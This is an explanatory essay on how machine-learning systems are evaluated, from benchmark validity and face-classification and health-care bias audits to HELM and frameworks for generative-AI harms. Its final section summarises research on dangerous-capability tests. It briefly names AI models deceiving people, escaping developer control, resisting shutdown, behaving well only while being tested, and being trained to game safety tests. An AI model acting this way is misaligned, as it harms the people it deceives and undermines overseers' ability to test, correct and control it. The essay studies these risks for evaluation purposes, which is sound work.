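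Other researchers thought Wagstaff had looked for impact in the wrong place. Mikio Braun's group in Berlin worked on brain-computer interfaces, bioinformatics and computer security, and eventually had to publish in those fields' journals and conferences, so a survey of ICML papers would miss that work. In *Is Machine Learning Losing Impact?* (Braun, 2012) he also defended abstract research, arguing that knowledge tied to one application is hard to transfer to another. But he agreed with Wagstaff that researchers got too little information back from applications about what their methods could and couldn't do.

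Cheng Soon Ong replied on the blog Open Thoughts with the post *Machine Learning already matters* (2012). His examples include the iPhone's voice assistant Siri, Gmail's sorting of important messages, and the software that decides which data from particle accelerators to keep. He wrote that people overlook machine learning's impact because it fades into the background once it succeeds. He considered the fifth challenge already solved by a website that recommended drugs for people with HIV.

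### Whether the test rig predicts performance on the road

A rig test is useful only if engines that do well on the rig also do well in vehicles. Benchmarks have a good record of picking out better methods. A few months after Lawrence wrote, AlexNet won on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls the surge of neural-network research in the 2010s "a triumph for the benchmarking enterprise".

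Practical tasks are a harder test of the analogy. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested models with ImageNet scores between 57% and 83% on six datasets collected to solve real problems, such as sorting pictures from wildlife cameras or satellites. On several datasets, models with higher ImageNet scores did not consistently perform better. Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024), in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, report that on many satellite-imaging problems a random forest, a fairly simple older method, works better than the neural networks that computer-vision researchers admire most.

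Wagstaff herself returned to Lawrence's example of handwritten digits. For *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) she assembled 10,000 ZIP codes from images of single digits, with all five digits of each code in the same person's handwriting. She then ran seven classifiers trained on MNIST. They finished in the same order as on single digits, which supports Lawrence. The best, a neural network, misread 0.83% of single digits and 2.99% of ZIP codes. An increase was predictable, since one wrong digit spoils the whole code. If a classifier misreads each digit independently with probability $e$, it misreads five-digit codes at a rate of

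$$1-(1-e)^5,$$

which is 4.1% for this network. The true figure was lower, probably in part because ZIP codes contain a different mix of digits from MNIST. The best random forest misread 10% of the codes, so the newer method would have saved Friedman's post office a lot of trouble.

The score on single digits did not show how errors would affect mail delivery. About half of the network's misreadings produced a ZIP code that doesn't exist, which a machine can flag. The rest produced a real code for the wrong place. Error rates also varied by region. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, misread 7% of codes nationally, and in Puerto Rico its error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the network's. In one Rocky Mountain area, its error rate was 5 points lower than the network's. The average area had only about 100 test codes, so the 5-point gap may be due to chance. The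 test was more realistic than scoring single digits, but its digits came from the same handwriting collection as MNIST, and it did not reproduce the conditions of a post office.

These results support a limited version of Lawrence's analogy. Benchmark scores predict performance on a job well when the job is made up of the same tasks as the benchmark, as reading a ZIP code is made up of reading digits, and less reliably when it isn't. His other criterion, demand, is weaker, because the people who buy a method are often not the people it affects. For example, employers could buy a lot of CV-screening software that mostly copies their recruiters' mistakes.

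### Attributing an impact to a system

Measuring impact directly means showing that the system caused it. A country's Human Development Index rises and falls for many reasons, and nobody can observe the same country without the system. Showing that a system averted a war is harder still, because the war didn't happen.

Even the fifth challenge, saving a single life, is hard to verify. Ong gave no figures on what happened to the HIV patients, whose doctors might have prescribed the same drugs anyway. Charles Parker of the software company BigML wrote in *Matter over Mind in Machine Learning* that this challenge might already have been met, depending on what "saved" means. Some patient very probably owes their life to such a system, but neither Ong nor Parker shows this, and neither suggests that any of the other five challenges has been met. A trial with a comparison group could show that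 fewer patients died when doctors used a system, but not which patients would have died without it. Even the large Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, whose full results appeared in 2026, counted cancers rather than deaths.

Such evidence also takes a long time to collect. In *Machine learning for healthcare that matters*, Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues (2024), including Wagstaff, judged that machine learning's impact on health care was still limited. Researchers had published several hundred predictive models for COVID-19, but only a handful were promising enough to use in hospitals. Career pressure is part of the explanation, because the projects most likely to help patients can take many years, while students and junior academics need results much sooner.

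Rolnick and colleagues suggest a practical middle course they call application-driven research, in which researchers start from a real problem and let its users help decide what to measure. A program that maps land cover from satellite images must process huge areas on limited equipment, so the amount of computing it needs matters as well as its accuracy. Ecologists who use a program to count animals in photographs need to know how certain it is about each identification. If a model will work in regions it has never seen, a test on randomly chosen examples can greatly overstate its performance, so researchers should hold back whole regions for testing. Tests like these are much quicker than following final outcomes, but they still rely on the users being right about what matters.

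This approach also addresses Braun's worry about transfer. Researchers developed Fourier neural operators, a type of neural network, to solve equations of fluid flow, and others have since used them to sharpen climate data and predict the properties of materials. But Rolnick and colleagues complain that reviewers at the main conferences reject such work because it doesn't use the familiar benchmarks or the method looks too simple.

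### Benefits without harms

Wagstaff asked researchers to count benefits, but her challenges set no limit on the harm a system could do to other people. A court that jailed someone based on a faulty analysis would meet the first challenge, and an insurer could meet the second by wrongly refusing $100 million in claims.

Wagstaff gave harm some attention. Her examples included poisonous mushrooms and unnecessary operations, and in a paragraph on risk she asked who is to blame when a system makes a mistake and how committed its designers must be to maintaining it. But she treated these worries as obstacles to adoption that the field could overcome with technology, education and support, and she did not propose measuring how many people a system hurt.

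In one of Parker's hypothetical cases, a program halves the cost of cancer screening but raises the rate of undetected cancers by 1%. The program would be a success if judged only by the money it saved. Someone still has to weigh the savings against the missed cancers, and Parker suspected that reviewers who had lost relatives to cancer would weigh them differently from other reviewers.

In their 2024 health-care paper, Balagopalan and colleagues include harm and fairness in the goals. One of their four new challenges is to use a system in an American hospital to cut the gap in maternal deaths between Black and white women by at least half. Another is for a system that predicts when patients will deteriorate to keep at least 95% of its initial accuracy and effect on mortality for ten years, in every demographic group. They would also reward researchers for ending projects that turn out to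 do harm. Rolnick and colleagues acknowledge that some applications damage society, but they say little about how researchers choose applications or who decides what counts as a solution.

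## 2018 to 2022: unequal errors and the case against general benchmarks

Wagstaff had asked researchers to measure how much good their systems did. By 2018, software that learned from data was influencing who got a job, a loan or extra medical care, and some researchers began to study how often it made mistakes and whom they affected.

### Who bore the errors

Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold software that labels a face in a photograph as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the three products in April and May 2017. The companies' documentation gave no accuracy figures on the existing benchmarks for this task.

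Those benchmarks would have been little help anyway. In IJB-A, a US government collection of faces meant to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin, and only 4.4% were women with darker skin. So Buolamwini and Gebru built their own benchmark from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries for the high share of women in their parliaments and the range of skin tones. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker".

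| Product | Error rate, everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the overall figures could conclude that the software was right about nine times in ten, whoever was in the picture. But an overall error rate is a weighted average,

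$$e = \sum_g w_g e_g,$$

where $e_g$ is the error rate for group $g$ and $w_g$ is that group's share of the test. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the parliamentary portraits. With the mix of people in IJB-A, and the same error rate for each group, IBM's overall error would drop from 12.1% to about 5%. The software would be just as bad for darker-skinned women. The people who assemble a benchmark therefore settle part of the score when they choose whose faces to include.

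Researchers call the remedy disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting results for each group separately instead of as one average. It works with existing metrics but requires enough people in every group. The South African portraits, for example, included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so an error rate of zero for them is weak evidence that a system is accurate for that group.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs explained the gap, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. The gap remained when they looked only at the South African portraits, which were sharp and consistent. In that group, Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women but no men or lighter-skinned women.

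The cause is less certain. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that dark skin might go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the companies' training data. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites an analysis by Muthukumar, who concluded that skin type itself had minimal effect on the label. The cause matters to an engineer trying to fix the software, but it doesn't change the size of the gap.

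*Gender Shades* measured errors rather than harm. A wrong gender label may insult someone or have no effect. The paper raised concerns about police use of face recognition, where a confident mistake could lead to a false accusation, but it tested gender classification, which is a different task from recognising a person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms, including on whether two photographs show the same person. False match rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

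### The second test

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies two months before the press reported them. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall accuracy had improved too.

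They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had left out. Amazon's product mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, and neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men. The contrast suggests that publishing a company's bad results under its name leads it to fix the errors, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as well.

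IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the labels that its software gave with more than 99% confidence. So even an error rate broken down by group depends on choices that a company can make in its own favour.

Improving scores could also harm people. To make its training data more diverse, IBM assembled a dataset of faces from photographs on the website Flickr, uploaded by people who had not agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset. Equal accuracy also does not settle whether the police should use face recognition at all, since software that recognises everyone equally well makes it easier to watch everyone. In June 2020, after protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would stop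 selling the technology to the police, at least for a time.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found a fault in software used in American health care. Breaking the results down by race would have revealed it only if someone had also changed what they were measuring. Health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to choose the patients. At the large hospital in the study, the software automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of risk scores, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45%.

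The researchers obtained the scores, medical records and costs of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and did so about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

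A score $R$ passes this kind of check, called calibration, if patients with the same score have the same average outcome $Y$ whatever their race:

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

The two sides were nearly equal when $Y$ was cost, but not when it was illness. At the score where the software automatically put patients forward, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

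The reason is that the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several explanations, including poverty, discrimination, and distrust of doctors. Whatever the causes, software that predicts spending correctly will rate a Black patient as less needy than an equally sick white one. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

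They also trained three new versions of the software on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted.

| What the version predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
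| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each version did best on its own target and reasonably well on the others. The hospital could not use accuracy to choose between them, because the right choice depended on what the programme was for. Yet the share of Black patients in the group with the highest scores was nearly twice as large under one version as under another.

Doctors made the final decision for most patients but corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health among them would have made it 26.9%.

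The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

*Gender Shades* accepted the companies' own objective, labeling each face correctly, and showed that average accuracy gave a false impression of how well the products met it. The health software's overall average was reliable, as were its separate averages for Black and white patients. But these averages measured how well the software predicted spending, while hospitals used it to judge patients' need for care.

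Illness was itself a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that a hospital wants to find the patients who would benefit most, which means estimating how each would fare with and without the programme. Health systems assume that the sickest would benefit most. The study did not test this assumption, so it shows which patients the software passed over but not how much worse off this left them.

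### Which gap to close

Reporting results by group doesn't determine which difference between groups is unfair. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes a dispute over COMPAS, a score meant to predict whether a prisoner would reoffend after release. The news organisation ProPublica called the score racially discriminatory because its error rates differed by race. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that a given prediction was equally reliable for both racial groups.

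Both can be true at once. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 40 people in the first group, 30 of them correctly, and 16 in the second, 12 of them correctly. In both groups, it flags 60% of those who reoffend, and 75% of the people it flags reoffend. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%.

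Better engineering can't remove this conflict, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or groups that reoffend at the same rate. An evaluator has to decide which kind of mistake matters more, and that depends on what a court does with the score.

### What a leaderboard rewards

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, used economics to explain why leaderboards for language software gave developers so little reason to care about such faults. Economists call the benefit that a consumer gets from a product its utility. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treated the leaderboard as if it were a consumer of models, whose preferences anyone can read off the ranking. They admitted that this was unorthodox, but it let them compare the ranking with what people who use the models want. In simple notation, for a model $m$:

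$$U_{\text{leaderboard}}(m) = f(\text{rank}(m)), \qquad U_{\text{user}}(m) = g(a, c, r, \ldots)$$

Here $a$ is the model's accuracy, $c$ is how cheap and fast it is to run, and $r$ is how well it performs on unfamiliar data and for different groups of people. A typical leaderboard ranks models by accuracy alone, but an improvement in any of the other qualities can also make a model more useful to its users.

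The leaderboard's utility from a model rises only when the model's rank does. Suppose that the three models on a leaderboard score 78%, 81% and 92%, and that the best is large and expensive. A small new model would rank second with either 82% or 91%, so its developers would gain nothing in rank from the extra nine points, though someone who needs a cheap model would value every one of them.

The cost of running a model doesn't affect its ranking. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 held the record on several tasks, but it was too big for most researchers to reproduce, and OpenAI restricted access to it. Fairness doesn't affect the ranking either. Two models with the same average accuracy tie, even if one makes all its mistakes on the same group of people.

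Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledged exceptions. One leaderboard, StereoSet, ranked models by how unbiased they were. Developers had also built more efficient models without any reward from a leaderboard, because users wanted them. DistilBERT, for instance, was 40% smaller and 60% faster than the model it imitated and kept 97% of that model's language ability.

They proposed requiring leaderboards to publish each model's size, speed, energy use and performance on the group it serves worst, and to let each visitor weight these measures and re-rank the models. A leaderboard could also rank models for a whole type of user, such as game programmers who need quick responses, by asking those users what they would pay to halve a model's response time. Their preferences could also be inferred from the models they use, although companies seldom publish usage figures.

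This would serve the people who choose models, but the people affected by a model are often not the ones who choose it, and they don't set the weights. A hospital that cared only about predicting costs could have used such a leaderboard to find the software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and been satisfied with it.

### The museum of everything

Raji and colleagues objected to presenting a benchmark as a measure of a general ability, not to benchmarks themselves. Their examples were ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks that its creators described as a test of general language understanding.

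"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" compares general benchmarks to the museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* storybook, which is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through a room of things you find on a wall, a room of carrots, and a hall for tall things. Then he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. The museum could never hold the whole world, even with more rooms.

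The argument behind the joke is about construct validity. Shared tests began with practical tasks such as transcribing speech, where one can compare the test with the job. No job corresponds to "language understanding", so testing it would require a theory of the skills it consists of and tasks chosen to cover them.

GLUE's creators instead asked colleagues informally for ideas, received about 30, and narrowed them down mainly by practical criteria such as licensing, file formats, and whether existing models still had room to improve. The remaining tasks all involved classifying a sentence or a pair of sentences. They did not cover how context changes a sentence's meaning or properly test whether a model handles negation.

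ImageNet has similar gaps. Its creators took its categories, which range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach", from a database of English words. An analysis of the 2011 version found that 45% of the images came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Another study found that searching the web in Hindi instead of English brings up very different pictures of weddings, and even of spices. A high score on ImageNet is therefore evidence of how well a model classifies similar pictures, but not necessarily different ones.

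The objection to a test of general understanding is that there is no source from which to draw a fair sample, not simply that the test is finite. All tests are finite, and a fair sample of recordings can represent millions of others.

A benchmark's scores could still justify a broader interpretation if they predicted success on other tasks, but showing this requires evidence from outside the benchmark. Some such evidence exists for GLUE, where researchers first clearly demonstrated the strength of BERT, a language model that Raji and colleagues themselves call a breakthrough. Fang and colleagues' results for ImageNet were more mixed.

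Claims of generality can also lead to harm. Companies cite general benchmarks when they sell products for particular uses, and a good average can hide failures on minority groups, as *Gender Shades* had shown. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and called this a milestone "toward general AI". A customer can learn very little from that result about how well the model would do a particular job, such as screening medical letters.

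Raji and colleagues wanted benchmarks to go back to specific tasks. For broader questions they recommended other methods, such as audits like *Gender Shades*, studying a system's errors by type and by group, deliberately trying to make it fail, and removing parts of it to see what each contributes. These methods help researchers find out how a system fails, but they don't produce a single score to publicize.

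### What the most-cited papers discussed

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined whether researchers discussed harm in their papers, even if their scores left it out. It covered 100 of the most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and recorded what the paper presented as desirable.

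Of the papers, 96% presented performance as a virtue, 84% efficiency and 77% novelty. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Most of the papers (68%) did not mention any societal need or impact. Only 15% explained how the project connected to a societal need, and only 4% did so rigorously. Two papers referred to possible negative effects, and only one discussed them.

Pairs of researchers independently classified 40% of the papers and agreed substantially about both societal need and negative effects. Birhane and colleagues deliberately did not sample at random, because they wanted the papers that the field admired most. Lawrence's defence of engine designers applies here too, since someone who designs a general algorithm may have no particular use to discuss. But the defence can't explain why 32 papers mentioned a societal need or impact and only two mentioned a possible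 harm.

The study also argues that the field defines performance and efficiency in ways that favour those who are already powerful. This claim is an interpretation and is harder to check than the counts. But the share of papers with a company author did rise, from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019.

The sample ends just before NeurIPS changed its rules. According to the references in *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), the conference began to require a statement on societal impact in 2020 and introduced a checklist for authors in 2021. On the checklist reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), authors state whether their paper discusses both positive and negative impacts. They may answer that the question does not apply if they explain why, and they don't have to measure harm in either case.

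### A few datasets for everyone

Researchers were also relying on fewer datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, traced which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020, with records from Papers With Code, a website that catalogued machine-learning papers and results. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If papers on some task use $n$ datasets, and $x_i$ is the number of times they use dataset $i$, the coefficient is

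$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_i x_i}.$$

The coefficient is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median across tasks was 0.60. A task with four datasets would have that value if papers used them 60, 25, 10 and 5 times. Allowing for the size and age of each task, the coefficient rose by an estimated 0.11 in five years, although the trend was weaker in language research. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

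Researchers often used datasets built for other purposes. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation used a dataset designed for it. Eight datasets dominated face recognition, and their creators had since withdrawn two of them, one because of serious ethical violations.

Koch and colleagues don't think all of this is unhealthy. Researchers need some shared tests, and only a few institutions can afford to build large datasets or have access to material such as medical records. But if a group of people is missing from the few datasets everyone uses, hundreds of papers can report progress without anyone noticing that the methods fail for that group. A better dataset helps only if other researchers adopt it. For most of the tasks in the study, researchers had created more datasets than they had borrowed from other tasks, but they used the new ones less than the borrowed ones.

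### Dynabench and HELM

Other researchers kept the benchmark but changed how it worked, partly because models quickly reached top scores on fixed tests without becoming reliable. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mention an early proposal for a dynamic benchmark, which would keep changing and so be harder to tune a model to. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into *Dynabench*, a platform that began at Facebook.

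On Dynabench, a person tries to write a sentence or question that a current model gets wrong but other people would get right, and immediately sees the model's response. Other people check the answer, and the successful examples go into a new dataset. Researchers then train a better model and use it in the next round. The first tasks were answering questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and detecting sentiment and hate speech.

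Dynabench changed who wrote the test items and how long they stayed in use, but it still scored models on whether their answers were correct. Because its contributors were trying to trick the model, their examples show which mistakes are possible but not how often ordinary users would encounter them or what the consequences would be. Later in 2021, a team that included Ethayarajh added a ranking that let visitors set their own weights for accuracy, speed, memory use, robustness and fairness, much as he and Jurafsky had proposed.

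*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) addressed how narrow the scores were. Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University tested 30 language models under the same conditions. Developers had previously chosen their own tests, so models had results for an average of only 18% of HELM's 16 main scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising news. HELM raised this to 96%.

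For each scenario, the Stanford team measured as many of seven things as it could: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to changes such as typing errors, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. For one fairness test, the team rewrote the input in African American English to see whether accuracy fell. The team also mapped possible tasks, subjects and languages and stated which parts of that map HELM left out, which partly answers Raji and colleagues.

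With HELM, a developer could no longer report only accuracy and leave readers to assume the model did well on other measures. But the scenarios were still fixed inputs, mostly in English, and the team scored what the model wrote in response. To measure toxicity, for example, it ran the text through another program that rates offensiveness. Nobody had to read the text, so the score did not measure whether it hurt anyone.

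## 2023 and 2024: competing views of which harms to evaluate

Raji and colleagues had wanted AI benchmarks to return to specific tasks, but chatbots made that advice hard to follow. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people asked the same system to write marketing emails, do their homework, explain a diagnosis or keep them company. Chatbot testers therefore have to decide which harms to look for, unlike testers of CV-screening software, who know that it might hurt job applicants. In 2023, three groups of researchers published different answers about which harms to test for.

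### A list of social impacts

After workshops with experts from companies, universities, civil society and government, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) took the broadest view of which harms to evaluate in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*. Their guide covers social impacts over any time period but concentrates on measurable harms. They included only impacts that researchers had already documented or that followed directly from current and emerging methods.

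Seven categories on their list concern what they call the base system, meaning a model and its components, such as training data, before anyone has chosen a use for it.

| Category | What an evaluator can measure | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Which groups a model associates with which jobs or traits | Categories such as race mean different things in different places |
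| Cultural values and sensitive content | How often a model produces hateful or violent material | Programs that score toxicity tend to flag mere mentions of an identity |
| Disparate performance | Accuracy for each language, dialect or group | Small groups have little data |
| Environmental costs | Energy use and carbon emissions | Information about emissions is scarce |
| Privacy and data protection | Whether a model repeats personal details from its training data | The evaluator may need access to that data |
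| Financial costs | The price of training and running a model | Labour and other hidden costs are hard to trace |
| Data and content moderation labour | The pay, conditions and psychological support of people who label data | Outsourcing obscures who is responsible for them |

Several of these categories cover harms that are unrelated to the quality of a model's answers, so testing the answers would not detect them. For example, companies often charge for language models by the token, a fragment of text. Sentences in a language that was missing from the training data can break into more tokens, so speakers of that language pay more for the same request. Another example is the distress of a contractor who labels descriptions of child abuse all day.

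The rest of the list covers effects on people and society in five areas: trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and the environment. Solaiman and colleagues found fewer general methods for evaluating these effects, because they depend on how people use a system.

The best argument for this approach is that a developer can start on it before release, without guessing what customers will do. Some findings, such as a model that reveals strangers' medical records, are unacceptable whatever the use. A standard list also makes omissions visible, and reviewers have since counted how much developers report in each category. But the list doesn't rank the harms by importance, so a company with time for one more evaluation can't tell from it whether to measure carbon emissions, stereotypes or contractors' pay. The list also includes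 little about harms that nobody has seen yet.

### Three layers of evaluation

At Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, objected to judging safety by testing a model in isolation. They borrowed an idea from safety engineering. Engineers once looked for faults in each component of a system and treated the combined results as an assessment of the whole. That misses dangers that arise from the way components and people interact, so Weidinger and colleagues proposed evaluating AI at three layers:

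1. At the capability layer, evaluators test the AI system and its parts. They might check how often it makes factual errors or what its training data contains.
2. At the human interaction layer, they study people who use the system or see its output. Do users trust it too much, and does it work better for some of them than for others?
3. At the systemic impact layer, they look for effects on institutions, the economy and the environment, such as lost jobs or falling trust in the news.

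Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and can estimate systemic effects before release from forecasts or the history of similar technologies. Weidinger and colleagues would make developers mainly responsible for the capability layer, and companies that build products on a model mainly responsible for the human interaction layer. Governments and other outsiders are often in the best position to study systemic effects.

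### Misinformation at each layer

In May 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. Misinformation is the example Weidinger and colleagues work through in most detail.

At the capability layer, an evaluator can measure how often a system produces falsehoods. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Other tests compare a model's statements with Wikipedia. But a false output doesn't necessarily mislead anyone. Few people will believe a video of a cat scuba diving, while a genuine photograph can mislead if someone attaches it to a false claim. Weidinger and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how believable the output is and whether it concerns a sensitive subject, such as an election. Tests like these could have shown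 that an image generator would draw a realistic explosion at a government building.

Finding out who would believe synthetic content requires experiments at the human interaction layer, where researchers ask people to tell it from real content or measure whether exposure changes their beliefs. Results vary from person to person. In one study, people were better at spotting deepfake videos when the person shown matched their own demographic group. Remedies need testing too, because putting warning labels on some false stories can make people more inclined to believe unlabeled ones.

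The fall in the stock market belongs to the systemic layer. It depended on whether editors checked the picture before they published it, and no test of an image generator measures that. At this layer, researchers can survey trust in the media over several years or estimate how much online content is synthetic. One team studied how a generative AI system affected what people write for one another. It compared places with different levels of access to the system by their activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions.

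Tracing a harm in this way shows where someone could interrupt it. If most people already disbelieve a certain kind of fake, making the generator refuse to produce it gains little, and if editors are the weak point, newsrooms need better checks. But tracing takes time, and its results are uncertain because trust in the news falls for many reasons and an experiment with a small group can miss an effect that is slight for each person but large across a country. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that early evaluations are less accurate, while later ones have less influence on how developers build a system. An evaluator also can't tell from the layers which harm to trace first.

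### Tests for catastrophic abilities

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) did set a priority. They wanted developers to test for abilities that could contribute to harm on an extreme scale, for example tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a political upheaval such as a war between states. The 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes, and two of them, Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel, also worked on the three-layer framework.

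They list nine such abilities:

- attacking computer systems
- deceiving people
- persuading and manipulating people
- political strategy
- acquiring or building weapons
- planning over long periods
- developing other AI systems
- situational awareness, which includes recognising a test
- self-proliferation, or escaping a developer's control and running copies elsewhere

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has one of these abilities. In a game at Google DeepMind called "Make-me-say", for example, the model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Evaluators also have to try hard to bring out what a model can do, with better prompts or extra training, or they may underestimate it. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers discovered that it did much better on some problems when they prompted it to reason step by step.

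Shevlane and colleagues proposed combining these tests with alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for instance by resisting shutdown. They expected alignment evaluations to be harder, partly because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test.

The results are meant to inform decisions such as whether a developer should delay training, restrict who can use a model, or not release it. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims of its own.

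The best argument for this priority is that society can't wait to learn from experience about a harm that kills tens of thousands of people. *Gender Shades* documented a fault in products already on sale, and the companies then improved them. With a biological weapon, the first documented case might be an attack that kills that many people.

Shevlane and colleagues deliberately exclude harms caused by models that do important tasks badly, because they think existing tests are better suited to them. The mistakes documented in *Gender Shades* would therefore be outside their scope. They also exclude structural risks, which depend especially on social, political and economic forces outside the model.

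Testing also has dangers. Publishing a result may show others that a weapon is possible. Developers may train a model to pass a test without making it safer, which Shevlane and colleagues compare to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

### Severity, probability and evidence

| | Solaiman and colleagues | Weidinger and colleagues | Shevlane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Any level, with no ranking | Any level, including effects too slight to see in one person | Only extreme harm |
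| Probability | High for many items, because they have already happened | Ranges from observed harms to anticipated ones | Unknown |
| Evidence | Documented impacts and existing measurements | Tests, experiments and studies of society | Tests of ability, scenarios and expert opinion |
| Who is affected | Often minorities, speakers of less common languages and data workers | Users first, then institutions and the public | Potentially anyone, including people who never use AI |

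One could try to settle the matter by multiplying severity by probability. An attack that would kill 50,000 people has an expected toll of five deaths a year if its annual probability is 1 in 10,000, and 500 if it is 1 in 100. The whole dispute could turn on that difference, and a dangerous-capability evaluation doesn't resolve it. For deliberate misuse, the probability is roughly

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{attempt} \mid \text{able}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}),$$

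where "able" means that the model can give the help an attacker needs. The test provides evidence about the first factor. The rule for treating a model as highly dangerous in effect sets the second to 1, by assuming that someone will try. That is a reasonable precaution for a company deciding whether to release a model. It doesn't produce a probability that anyone can compare with the chance that a chatbot will give worse medical advice in Hindi than in English.

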